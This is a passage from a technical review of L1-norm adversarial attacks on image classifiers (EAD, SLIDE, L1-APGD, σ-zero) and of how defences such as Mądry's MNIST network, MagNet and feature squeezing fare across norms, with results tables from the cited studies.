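| 50 | 80.6% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| 60 | 67.9% | 90.0% | 89.6% |

EAD reached 98.6% at its best setting, compared with 87.4% for Carlini–Wagner. The difference was greatest for the hardest target class of each digit, where EAD's best rate was 87.0% and Carlini–Wagner's was 30.5%.

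Chen and colleagues attribute EAD's better transfer to its shrinking and thresholding, which they think makes the Carlini–Wagner search more robust. But EAD had a clear lead only at high confidence. At κ = 30 or below, Carlini–Wagner was usually slightly ahead. The researchers also note that when κ is too large, the optimiser may fail to find an example that satisfies it on the first network. The success rates don't distinguish these failures from examples that were found but didn't transfer. EAD's lead could therefore come partly from a search that succeeds more often at high κ, rather than from a special tendency of sparse perturbations to transfer. Reporting success on the first network at each κ would settle the matter.

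Perturbation size does not explain the difference. At κ = 40, the perturbations in successful examples from Carlini–Wagner and from EAD under the L1 rule had almost the same average L2 norm, 4.98 and 4.91, and EAD's had a smaller L1 norm. Perturbations of this size are still large. At EAD's best setting, the average L1 norm was 66, the same as from turning 66 of the 784 pixels from black to white.

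The gradient attacks transferred less than 2% of the time, but this is weak evidence of how well they can transfer. The researchers had selected the smallest perturbation that fooled the first network, and these attacks have no confidence parameter to strengthen it. A larger perturbation budget would have much the same effect as raising such a parameter, as Szegedy and colleagues found when they enlarged their perturbations. The comparison also used only one pair of networks and one dataset of digits.

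### Adversarial training with both kinds of example

If L1 and L2 attacks exploit different weaknesses, training on both kinds of example should help more than training on either alone. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 1,000 MNIST training digits and attacked each one towards all nine wrong labels. This gave 9,000 examples from Carlini–Wagner and 9,000 from EAD under the L1 rule. They added one set or both to the ordinary training data, trained new networks and attacked them again. The table gives the average L1 and L2 norms each attack then needed.

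| Examples added | Carlini–Wagner: L1 / L2 | EAD, L1 rule: L1 / L2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.46 / 1.972 | 14.11 / 2.211 |
| EAD | 26.11 / 2.468 | 17.04 / 2.653 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 24.97 / 2.470 | 15.49 / 2.628 |
| Both | 27.32 / 2.513 | 16.83 / 2.660 |

After training on either EAD or Carlini–Wagner examples, both attacks needed larger changes to succeed, and all the networks kept a test accuracy of at least 99%. Training on either set raised the L2 norm that Carlini–Wagner needed by 25%. The L1 norm that EAD needed rose by 21% after training on EAD examples and by 10% after training on Carlini–Wagner examples.

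The evidence that the two sets complement each other is weak. Against Carlini–Wagner, adding both sets raised the L2 norm by less than 2% over the better single set. Against EAD, it lowered the L1 norm from 17.04 to 16.83. The combined set also contains twice as many examples, so even the small gains may come from the extra examples rather than from mixing two norms.

None of the networks became robust in the usual sense, since both attacks still succeeded on every digit when given a random target. The training was also much weaker than that of Mądry and colleagues. In IBM's *EAD* code, the training program loads the adversarial digits from saved files instead of attacking the network again at every step. The network therefore learns to resist a fixed set of examples, while the attacker can find new ones.

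## Attacks under an L1 budget since the elastic-net attack

The L1 gradient attack that EAD beat in 2017 took L2 steps, so the comparison did not show how well a gradient attack could do with steps suited to L1. Projected gradient descent (PGD) with the steepest L1 step, the obvious choice, is a poor attack. Researchers corrected the step in 2019 and the projection in 2021. The resulting attack fooled networks within an L1 budget of 12 on many images where EAD had failed.

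### One value at a time

The steepest L1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient. This is very slow in PGD, because each step requires a forward and a backward pass. Twenty steps can change at most 20 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed a denser step called sparse L1 descent (SLIDE). Each step changes the values whose gradient components are in the top few per cent by size, moving them all by the same amount in the direction of their gradient's sign. SLIDE skips any value already at 0 or 1 that the step would push out of the valid range. With g = (4, 2, −1, 0.5), a step of L1 length 0.4 that uses the top half of the components is (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0). It raises a linear loss by 1.2, compared with 1.6 for the steepest step, but it changes two values at once.

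On undefended networks, SLIDE raised the loss far more than PGD with the steepest step did. It was about as strong as EAD. On CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget of 7.8, an L-infinity-trained network had a robust accuracy of 19.4% under SLIDE and 17.6% under EAD. An L1-trained network had 66.6% under both attacks.

The best percentage depends on the network. Croce and Hein tried five settings on 12 CIFAR-10 networks. Changing the top 1% of values (31 values) at each step worked best on eight of them, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. A poor choice can weaken the attack considerably. One network's robust accuracy was 51.8% at the 3% setting and 71.7% at 0.1%.

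### Two projections that give different points

SLIDE satisfies both the budget and the pixel box by projecting onto the L1 ball and then clipping every value to the range from 0 to 1. Croce and Hein showed in *Mind the Box* that this often leaves part of the budget unused.

Suppose an image has the three values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the L1 budget is 0.5, and gradient steps have raised the values by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Projecting these changes onto the L1 ball means soft thresholding them by an amount λ, chosen so that their absolute values add up to the budget.

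| | First change | Second change | Third change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the gradient steps | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| L1 projection, λ = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The same after clipping | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Exact projection, λ = 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The first value can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves 0.2 of the budget unused. The exact projection accounts for the box when computing λ, so that 0.2 goes to the other two values. Its result is also closer to where the gradient steps ended, at a Euclidean distance of 0.54 instead of 0.62.

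In general, let uᵢ be the change before projection and rᵢ the room that value i has in that direction. The exact projection gives each change the size

max(0, min(|uᵢ| − λ, rᵢ))

and chooses λ so that these sizes add up to ε. If clipping alone brings the total within the budget, λ is zero. As λ grows, the total falls along a line that bends at no more than 2n points, where a change either drops below its limit or reaches zero. Sorting those points and going through them in order finds λ, so the cost grows as n log n, the same as for the standard sorting method that projects onto the L1 ball alone.

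EAD also shrinks each change and then clips the result, but it always shrinks by β. The exact projection instead shrinks by an amount λ that it recalculates at each step to fit the budget.

Clipping leaves the most budget unused when the steps are sparse. In a simulation with random images, steps that changed fewer than 50 values ended well inside the L1 ball after the two-stage projection, while the exact projection kept them on the ball's surface. An attack using the two-stage projection therefore cannot easily reach a large part of the allowed set, including many points that use the whole budget. Switching to the exact projection improved almost every attack that Croce and Hein tried, including SLIDE.

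### The steepest step inside the pixel box

The box also changes the best step for a linear loss. The attacker should move the value with the largest gradient as far as the box allows, then the value with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. With g = (4, 2, −1, 0.5), a budget of 0.4 and a first value of 0.9, the first value can rise by only 0.1. If the second value has enough room, it can rise by the remaining 0.3. The loss then rises by 1.0, compared with 1.6 without the box.

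If the image's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each has room for a change of 0.5 on average, so an attack must change slightly more than 2ε values to use up a budget of ε. For a budget of 12, Croce and Hein calculate an expected number of 24.7 and prove a lower bound of 18.5. This partly justifies SLIDE's use of 31 values per step, but the right number depends on the image and the gradient, whereas SLIDE fixes it in advance.

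### How L1-APGD adapts

Changing even 25 values per step is slow for an attack with only 100 steps. Croce and Hein's L1-APGD, an L1 version of Auto-PGD, therefore starts with dense steps and gradually makes them sparser. The first steps change a fifth of all values, which is 614 on CIFAR-10. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack counts how many values in its best image so far differ from the original, and the next steps change two thirds of that number. By the end, the number is usually about 2ε, although nothing forces it towards that value.

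The step size starts at ε. If the number of values per step has fallen by no more than 5% since the last check, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. If the number has fallen by more than that, the attack resets the step size to ε and restarts from the best image.

The most damaging perturbations tend to lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, which a search may need many steps to reach. These points are inside any larger L1 ball, so L1-APGD starts its search in a larger one. For a budget of 12, it spends 30% of its iterations in a ball of 36, 30% in a ball of 24 and the last 40% in the ball of 12, projecting the image onto the smaller set before each new phase. In Croce and Hein's test on two networks, L1-APGD with 25 iterations beat the earlier PGD attacks with 100, even without the larger balls.

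L1-AutoAttack combines L1-APGD under two losses with L1 versions of FAB and Square Attack.

### How far EAD overstates robustness

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with an L1 budget of 12. They ran EAD with the L1 rule, β = 0.01 and nine searches of 1,000 iterations. The 2019 Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original. The table shows robust accuracy under each attack for five of the 12 networks.

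| Network trained against | No attack | EAD | SLIDE | Brendel–Bethge | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 88.7% | 12.5% | 8.7% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| L-infinity, with extra unlabelled images | 90.3% | 26.2% | 13.6% | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| L2 | 91.5% | 36.4% | 30.6% | 27.5% | 26.9% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 82.1% | 50.1% | 51.7% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| L1 | 87.1% | 63.3% | 65.9% | 59.9% | 60.3% |

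Robust accuracy averaged 9 percentage points higher under EAD than under L1-AutoAttack across the 12 networks. The gap was 2.6 to 3.6 points for the four networks whose training included L1 perturbations, and 7.6 to 17.9 points for the other eight. The L1-trained network in the last row was trained on examples generated by L1-APGD, which may have made it unusually resistant to that attack. But the other three L1-trained networks weren't trained on such examples, and their gaps were about as small.

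Errors of this size can put networks in the wrong order. Under EAD, the network trained with extra unlabelled images had a robust accuracy of 26.2%, higher than the 24.4% of another L-infinity-trained network. L1-AutoAttack reversed the order, reducing the first network to 8.3% and the second to 15.1%. Running EAD for longer does not reliably strengthen the attack. On the network trained with extra images, EAD with nine searches of 100 iterations left an accuracy of 25.1%, slightly lower than with ten times as many iterations.

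EAD also requires more computation. Its nine searches take up to 18,000 forward and backward passes per image. L1-AutoAttack takes roughly 9,000 when all four of its attacks fail on an image, and can stop early when one succeeds. In a shorter test on one network, 100 iterations of L1-APGD took 27 seconds for 1,000 images, and EAD's nine searches of 100 iterations each took 105 seconds in total. At those settings, the L-infinity-trained network in the first row kept 8.0% accuracy under L1-APGD and 14.5% under EAD.

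EAD can therefore still show that a network is vulnerable, but it is a poor measure of how robust the network is, especially one without L1 training. On one network with masked gradients, accuracy was 34.4% under EAD and 20.2% under the gradient-free Square Attack alone.

### Attacks that skip the search over c

EAD needs nine searches to find c, the weight on misclassification. Rony, Granger and colleagues point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and networks. Their attack, ALMA, adjusts the weight after every step of a single run, raising it while the network still gives the correct label and lowering it once the label is wrong.

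These adjustments can make the weight spike, which pushes the image further from the original than necessary. ALMA smooths them by averaging each new weight with the previous ones. For one MNIST digit under L2, smoothing reduced the size of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. In Croce and Hein's comparison, ALMA with 1,000 iterations left lower robust accuracy than EAD with 9,000 on 11 of the 12 networks, usually by less than two points. On the remaining network, which had masked gradients, ALMA left robust accuracy at 75.0%.

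PDPGD's proximal step for L1 is soft thresholding, so it keeps EAD's central operation but drops the squared L2 term and the outer search.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared L1 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, with a limit of 2,000 passes per image. It scored the attacks with the optimality measure that Scionis and colleagues later adopted.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
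|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 93.2% | 97.3% |
| L1-APGD | 90.9% | 98.0% |
| L1-APGD, targeted | 85.4% | 94.8% |
| EAD | 70.0% | 90.7% |

EAD came fifth on both datasets. The limit on passes put it at a disadvantage, because it allowed a ninth of the passes that EAD's usual nine searches can take. On ImageNet, EAD used about 600 passes on average, fewer than any other attack in the top five.

The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of attack. EAD scored 70.0% on CIFAR-10 in the Foolbox library but 53.3% in another library, ART. L1-APGD fell from 90.9% to about 26% in ART, because ART's version defaults to five random starts and used up its passes before trying smaller budgets. A robustness figure from "EAD" or "APGD" is hard to interpret without knowing which code produced it.

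### The L1 ensembles of 2026

Scionis and colleagues left EAD out of the pool of attacks they used to build their ensembles. The L1 version of their own attack, APGD-min, keeps L1-APGD's sparse steps and exact projection. The table shows how many queries per image each attack received under L1 and L0.

| Attack | L1, 4,000 queries | L1, 12,000 queries | L0, 4,000 queries | L0, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
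| APGD-min, cross-entropy | 1,900 | 5,000 | – | – |
| APGD-min, DLR loss | 1,000 | 4,000 | – | – |
| PDPGD | 800 | 2,700 | 600 | 3,200 |
| FMN | 300 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| ALMA | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| σ-zero (L0 only) | – | – | 3,200 | 8,500 |

APGD-min received about three quarters of the L1 queries at both sizes. At the standard L1 budgets, the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat L1-AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 test networks and lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points on average. The largest drop was on an ImageNet network, from 34.5% to 32.0%. L1-AutoAttack's figures have therefore held up well since 2021, and better attacks would, if anything, show that EAD overestimates robustness by slightly more than L1-AutoAttack indicates.

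The four L1 attacks in this pool each minimise or limit the L1 norm alone, without an explicit elastic-net penalty. This suits a benchmark that scores attacks by L1 and gives no credit for a small L2 norm. A squared L2 term would still help an attacker who wants to change few values without changing any of them very much. Rony and colleagues mention one attack, StrAttack, that developed the elastic-net idea further by generalising EAD.

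### Counting changed values with σ-zero

The L0 count of changed values gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because a small adjustment to a change almost never alters it. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ)

With the paper's setting of σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.032 as about a half and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack adds this sum, divided by n, to a loss that is zero once the network misclassifies the image, so it needs no weight c. The loss dominates while the label is correct, pushing the image towards the boundary, and once the label is wrong the attack reduces only the count.

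The smooth count alone leaves small changes in every value, so σ-zero also sets every change below a threshold to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image fools the network, and falls otherwise. σ-zero leaves the remaining changes as they are, because shrinking them would not lower the count, whereas EAD's soft thresholding shrinks them too.

The table gives the median number of values that each attack changed, counting the three colours of a pixel separately.

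| Network | EAD | PDPGD | FMN | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained | 90 | 63 | 26 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, L1-trained | 800 | 75 | 52 | 32 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 460 | – | 12 | 5 |

EAD does badly here partly because it is not designed to minimise the number of changed values, and L0 counts a tiny change the same as a large one. But σ-zero also needed fewer changes than the L0 versions of FMN and PDPGD. In *AttackBench*, which shares some of its researchers with the σ-zero paper, σ-zero's optimality was 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. It fooled the undefended ImageNet network on half of the images by changing no more than 5 of each image's 150,528 values.

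## Defences built for one norm and attacked under another

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues released an MNIST network they had trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, and they held a public competition to break it. The rules limited the change to each pixel to 0.3, which favoured L-infinity attacks over all others. Sharma and Chen, who had both helped to invent EAD, tested the network without that limit in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017).

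### Breaking the 0.3 rule

They used a transfer attack. They trained three undefended networks with the same layout as the defended one, built adversarial digits against all three together, and submitted them to the defended network. The test used 1,000 digits, each with a random wrong label as its target. For EAD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, they varied the confidence κ. For PGD, they tried budgets from 0.1 to 1 and kept the smallest one that gave the highest success rate. The norms in the table are averages over the successful examples.

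| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 93 | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 117 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| PGD, no random start | 75.1% | 145 | 7.4 | 0.92 |
| PGD, random start, budget 0.6 | 68.5% | 188 | 8.9 | 0.60 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 27.4% | 26 | 3.2 | 0.88 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 10 | 1.1% | 34 | 2.5 | 0.55 |

EAD reached the target label most often, and at κ = 50 its perturbations were smaller than Carlini–Wagner's in both L1 and L2. When any wrong label counted, all the attacks could exceed a 99% success rate, but PGD needed a perturbation limit of 0.8 to do so, and its perturbations had an average L1 norm of 270, compared with 58 for EAD.

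Sharma and Chen also compare PGD images made under an L-infinity limit of 0.8 with EAD images whose largest pixel change averaged 0.8. Noise covers the PGD images, while the EAD images look much closer to the originals. The PGD perturbations have an L1 norm 14 times as large, because PGD can change every pixel by up to 0.8 and EAD changes only a few. Sharma and Chen conclude that the L-infinity norm alone is a poor measure of visible distortion.

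The comparison supports that conclusion, but it makes EAD look like a better attack than it is. The clean-looking images come from κ = 10, where EAD caused a misclassification only 40% of the time. The targeted attack with 98.5% success needed an average L1 norm of 93, equivalent to turning 93 pixels, or 12% of the image, from black to white. Also, no one asked people to judge the images.

### What the experiment says about the defence

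Every attack in the table exceeds the limit the network was trained for. Even the PGD examples use twice the permitted change. The results therefore show that the threat model leaves out perturbations an attacker might well use, but not that the defence fails within its limit. Sharma and Chen have a point when they call the 0.3 rule unrealistic. Some researchers have described the network as overfitted to L-infinity, which Tramèr and Boneh consider somewhat unfair, since it does what its designers trained it to do.

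Sharma and Chen tried training the defence of Mądry and colleagues with a larger budget than the original. With training budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, accuracy under PGD at the same budget was 95.5%, 92.7% and 91.1%. At 0.4, accuracy fell to 11.35% on both attacked and unaltered digits. This is exactly the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so the network had almost certainly learned to classify every digit as a one.

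With a budget of 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no training could succeed. At 0.4 the task is still possible. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) put a filter that rounds every pixel value to 0 or 1 in front of an MNIST network. A pixel that starts below 0.1 stays below the cut-off of 0.5 after a change of 0.4, so the filter erases most of the perturbation. Under PGD with a budget of 0.4, an ordinary network with the filter was 87.6% accurate. Mądry and colleagues' network was 14.8% accurate without the filter and 94.2% accurate with it. So the network's robustness ended abruptly just past 0.3, even in the norm it was trained for.

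### Filters that ignore small changes

Tramèr and Boneh found the reason for this sharp edge in the network's first layer. Nearly all the filters there have very small weights. Three have one large weight each, and for a pixel of value x they compute approximately

max(0, 0.6(x − 0.3)), max(0, 1.34(x − 0.3)) and max(0, 0.86(x − 0.7))

Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white. If an attacker raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, all three filters still output zero. If the attacker lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, the second filter's output only drops from 0.94 to 0.54. An L-infinity attack within the budget therefore can't switch the first two filters on at a black pixel or off at a white one.

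An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a single black pixel all the way to 1, which switches on all three filters. Gradient-based attacks have trouble finding this change. The filters output zero for any pixel value below 0.3, so their gradients there are also zero and give the attack almost no information about which black pixels to change. Along the direction of a successful perturbation, the loss is flat at first and then jumps. This is gradient masking, although nobody designed the network to hide its gradients.

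Attacks that don't use gradients can still find adversarial examples. Tramèr and Boneh trained their own networks with the same architecture and attacked them with an L1 budget of 10 and an L2 budget of 2. They compared the gradient attacks SLIDE and PGD with the Pointwise Attack and the Boundary Attack, which use only the labels a network returns. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 digits.

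| Trained against | L1: SLIDE | L1: Pointwise | L2: PGD | L2: Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0% | 72.1% | 11.0% | 31.0% |
| L-infinity | 66.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| L1 | 78.6% | 91.6% | 53.0% | 69.7% |
| L2 | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% |

Gradient attacks were stronger on every network except the one trained against L-infinity, where they were weaker by more than 50 percentage points. A tester who ran only PGD would have judged that network slightly more robust under L2 than the network trained for L2. With all the attacks combined, it kept 12.1% accuracy under L1 and 11.3% under L2, about the same as the undefended network's 12.4% and 8.5%. On MNIST, at these budgets, L-infinity training gave practically no protection against L1 or L2 attacks. The L1-trained and L2-trained networks did just as badly under L-infinity attacks of 0.3, keeping 0% and 0.4% accuracy respectively.

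The L2-trained network could have reached a lower training loss by learning the same threshold filters, which resist L2 PGD better than the solution it learned. But its solution also resists attacks that don't use gradients. Tramèr and Boneh found it surprising that training reached this solution, which the training method doesn't guarantee.

The filters also help to explain why a transfer attack worked so well. Sharma and Chen took their gradients from undefended networks, so the masking did not affect their attack, but the resulting perturbations were much larger than necessary. Their untargeted EAD examples at κ = 50 had an average L2 norm of 5.8, whereas the Boundary Attack reduced accuracy to 14% with an L2 budget of 2.

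This trick does not work as easily on photographs, because their pixel values are spread across the whole range. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh found that an L-infinity-trained network kept 52.7% accuracy under the L1 Pointwise Attack but only 19.4% under SLIDE, so its gradients were evidently useful to SLIDE. The network was still much weaker under L1 than under L-infinity, where it kept 71.0% at a budget of 4/255. Robustness in one norm can therefore fail in another even without gradient masking.

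### MagNet

Mądry and colleagues stated which perturbations their network should withstand. Other defences of the time aimed to be more general. In *MagNet* (2017), Meng and Chen argue that a defence should not depend on how an attacker makes adversarial examples, and they train theirs without any.

MagNet uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal images reconstructs them well but unusual images badly. MagNet therefore rejects an image as an attack if the reconstruction differs too much from the original, or if the classifier gives the two very different probabilities. Otherwise, the classifier labels the reconstruction instead of the original. These checks should catch large perturbations, and the reconstruction, which Meng and Chen call reforming, should remove small ones.

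Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tested MagNet against an attacker who doesn't know it is there. They built untargeted examples against the undefended classifier, using 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and counted an attack as successful if the example passed the detectors and the classifier still misclassified the reconstruction. At each attack's best settings, Carlini–Wagner succeeded on 10% of MNIST digits and EAD on 90%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 52% and 80%.

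On MNIST, both attacks succeeded most often at a medium confidence of κ = 15, where the changes were too large for the autoencoder to repair but too small for the detectors to flag. Higher confidence made Carlini–Wagner's perturbations larger but no more successful, because the detectors caught more of them.

Strengthening MagNet helped much less against EAD than against Carlini–Wagner. On MNIST, adding two detectors that compare probabilities cut Carlini–Wagner's success rate to under 4% and EAD's best success rate to 56%. Widening the autoencoders from 3 filters per layer to 256 also improved the defence against Carlini–Wagner, but EAD's best success rate rose to 94% on both datasets. With both changes together on MNIST, EAD's best success rate was 66%.

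It is less clear why sparse changes get past the defence. Lu and colleagues point to EAD's soft thresholding, which removes changes from unimportant pixels, but this does not explain why the autoencoder fails to repair the changes that remain. Training on squared error might have made the autoencoders poor at handling L1 perturbations, but Lu and colleagues ruled this out as the explanation because autoencoders trained on absolute error were also vulnerable.

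Two problems limit what the experiment can establish. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the strong results in Meng and Chen's paper, so they attacked a MagNet they had trained themselves, which may have been weaker than the original. Their distortion figures for MNIST also contain an error. For the EAD setting with 90.2% success, they report an average L1 norm of 0.43 and an average L2 norm of 2.80, but a perturbation's L1 norm can't be smaller than its L2 norm. The success rates may still be correct, but we can't tell from these figures how much the attack changed the digits.

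MagNet's weakness also extends to L2. Carlini and Wagner had already broken it with a modified version of their L2 attack in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). Their attacker knew that MagNet protected the classifier but did not know the autoencoders' parameters. EAD is still a useful test because it needed even less knowledge.

### Feature squeezing

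The rounding filter that Xu and colleagues placed in front of an MNIST network is part of a larger defence called feature squeezing, which simplifies an image in ways that should hardly matter to a classifier. One kind of squeezer reduces the number of levels each pixel value can take. Another kind, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Their effects differ greatly depending on the norm used in the attack. The table shows how often a classifier gave the correct label after squeezing, for Carlini–Wagner examples aimed at the next class in the list. Without squeezing, accuracy was 0% on all of them.

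| Dataset and squeezer | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | L0 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 levels per value | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| MNIST, 3×3 median | 43% | 51% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 levels per value | 69% | 84% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 84% | 87% | 88% |

Rounding pixel values removes many small changes but leaves a change from black to white intact, so it does almost nothing against L0 attacks. A median filter removes isolated changes of any size. On MNIST, the filter worked better than rounding against L0 attacks but worse against L2 and L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, it worked about equally well against all three, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 94.8% to 89.3%.

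Xu and colleagues combine squeezers in a detector. For each squeezer, the detector adds up the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities for the original image and for the squeezed copy. It rejects the image if the largest of these totals exceeds a threshold, which they set to reject no more than 5% of normal images. The detector detected 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. These examples came from up to eleven attacks under L0, L2 and L-infinity, all by attackers who did not know about the detector.

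Those tests did not include an L1 attack, and their Carlini–Wagner examples used a confidence of only 10. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) added EAD and raised the confidence, again without giving the attacker any knowledge of the detector. The table shows how often untargeted examples fooled the classifier and passed the detector, for 100 images from each dataset.

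| κ | MNIST: Carlini–Wagner | MNIST: EAD | CIFAR-10: Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10: EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 24% | 32% | 46% |
| 20 | 15% | 80% | – | – |
| 30 | 64% | 95% | 78% | 78% |
| 40 | 87% | 97% | – | – |
| 50 | – | – | 96% | 94% |
| 70 | – | – | 100% | 100% |

EAD's advantage on MNIST is large at low confidence (κ). This may be because a change to a black pixel survives the rounding filter only if it raises the pixel past 0.5. At κ = 20, the largest pixel change averaged 0.92 for EAD and 0.67 for Carlini–Wagner, so more of EAD's changes probably crossed the cut-off. As κ rises, Carlini–Wagner's changes grow too and the gap closes.

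On CIFAR-10 the detector rounds values to 32 levels, so much smaller changes survive. EAD was ahead only at the lowest confidence. At κ = 50 it was two to four points behind in untargeted attacks and with two choices of target, although Sharma and Chen write that it did better in all cases. With 100 images, differences of that size mean little. Repeated sign steps, an L-infinity attack, also passed the CIFAR-10 detector every time, and the largest change averaged 0.07. On MNIST the same attack needed changes of about 0.9, which visibly damaged the digits.

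Feature squeezing thus failed mainly because the original tests used weak attacks, and the choice of norm made much difference only on MNIST. An attacker who knows about the squeezers can do even better. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes examples that a classifier labels the same way with and without squeezing, which keeps the difference in probabilities below the detector's threshold.

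### Cross-norm robustness in 2026

Today's leading defences rely on adversarial training, and researchers can test them under each norm with strong standard attacks. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 networks this way, most of them trained against L-infinity. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard budgets. Each network is named after the first author of its paper. The last row covers three networks from Singh and colleagues, so it gives ranges.

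| Network | Trained against | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: Gowal | L-infinity | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10: Rade | L-infinity | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-10: Rade | L2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10: Jiang | L1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet: Chen | L-infinity | 8.6% | 6.5% | 45.2% |
| ImageNet: Debenedetti | L-infinity | 36.0% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
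| ImageNet: Singh | L-infinity | 35–41% | 31–34% | 51–54% |

The two Rade networks are the best pair to compare because they share an architecture and come from the same paper. The L2-trained network was 13.5 points less accurate than the L-infinity-trained one under L-infinity attacks, but 11.4 points more accurate under L2 and 37.8 under L1. If an attacker could choose any of the three norms, accuracy would be at most 43.1% for the L2-trained network and at most 5.3% for the L-infinity-trained one.

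On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training also protects against L2 attacks, but barely against L1 attacks. On ImageNet, Chen's network loses most of its robustness under both L2 and L1 attacks. The attack budgets explain part of this difference, because the L2 budget is 16 times the L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 but 191 times on ImageNet. If the loss is roughly linear, a network that withstands the L-infinity attack should also withstand the L2 attack, provided that its gradient is spread over enough of the image's values. The effective number of values has to be at least 8% of the total on CIFAR-10 and 24% on ImageNet. A gradient concentrated on one object in a photograph could easily reach 8% but fall short of 24%.

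L1 attacks differ even more from what the network was trained on. They can change a single value by its full range, which is 32 times the L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10 and 64 times the limit on ImageNet. The linear estimate is unreliable for changes that large.

A similar calculation suggests why L1 training also does well under L2. Any perturbation with an L2 length of 0.5 that changes no more than 576 of the 3,072 values stays within the L1 budget of 12. L1 training therefore covers the concentrated L2 perturbations, while L-infinity training covers some of those that change at least 254 values.

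The ten ImageNet networks were all trained against L-infinity and faced the same budgets, yet they fall into two groups, so budgets can't be the whole explanation. Five keep between 34% and 41% accuracy under L1 and between 20% and 34% under L2. The other five keep less than 9% under L1 and less than 7% under L2. Chen's and Debenedetti's networks are less than one point apart under L-infinity, so L-infinity scores alone would not have revealed the gaps of 21 points under L2 and 27 under L1.

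Debenedetti's network is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, and Singh and colleagues studied how architecture and training affect robustness in norms that a network has not trained on. Either architecture or training may explain the gap between the groups, but the networks differ in too many ways for this comparison to separate the two. AutoAttack is somewhat weak under L2 on ImageNet, but the gap remains under the 12,000-query ensemble, which lowers Chen's L2 figure to 4.8% and the Singh networks' figures to between 27% and 31%.

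### Rankings that depend on the norm and the budget

Scionis and colleagues compare defences without fixing a budget. They plot each defence's accuracy against the attack budget and divide the area under that curve by the area under a combined curve. For each image, the combined curve uses the defence that took the largest perturbation to fool. A defence would score 100% only if it were the best on every image.

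Gowal's network ranks first of 20 under L-infinity, with a score of 88%, but 16th under L2 and 14th under L1. Jiang's L1-trained network ranks first under L1, third under L2 and 16th under L-infinity. The most extreme case is a network that Zhong and colleagues trained against L0. It ranks first under that norm, but at the standard budgets its robust accuracy is 0.2% under L1, 7.4% under L2 and zero under L-infinity. These scores come from gradient attacks alone, so a network that masks its gradients, as the MNIST network does, could rank too high.

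Robustness that carries over from L-infinity to L2 at a small budget can disappear at a larger one. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, Gowal's network is two points ahead of Jiang's. Over the whole curve, however, Jiang's scores 74% and Gowal's 54%, so Jiang's must be well ahead at other budgets, almost certainly larger ones. This is consistent with the linear estimate, since doubling the L2 budget to 1.0 quadruples the effective count that L-infinity training needs, from 254 values to about 1,016, or a third of the image.

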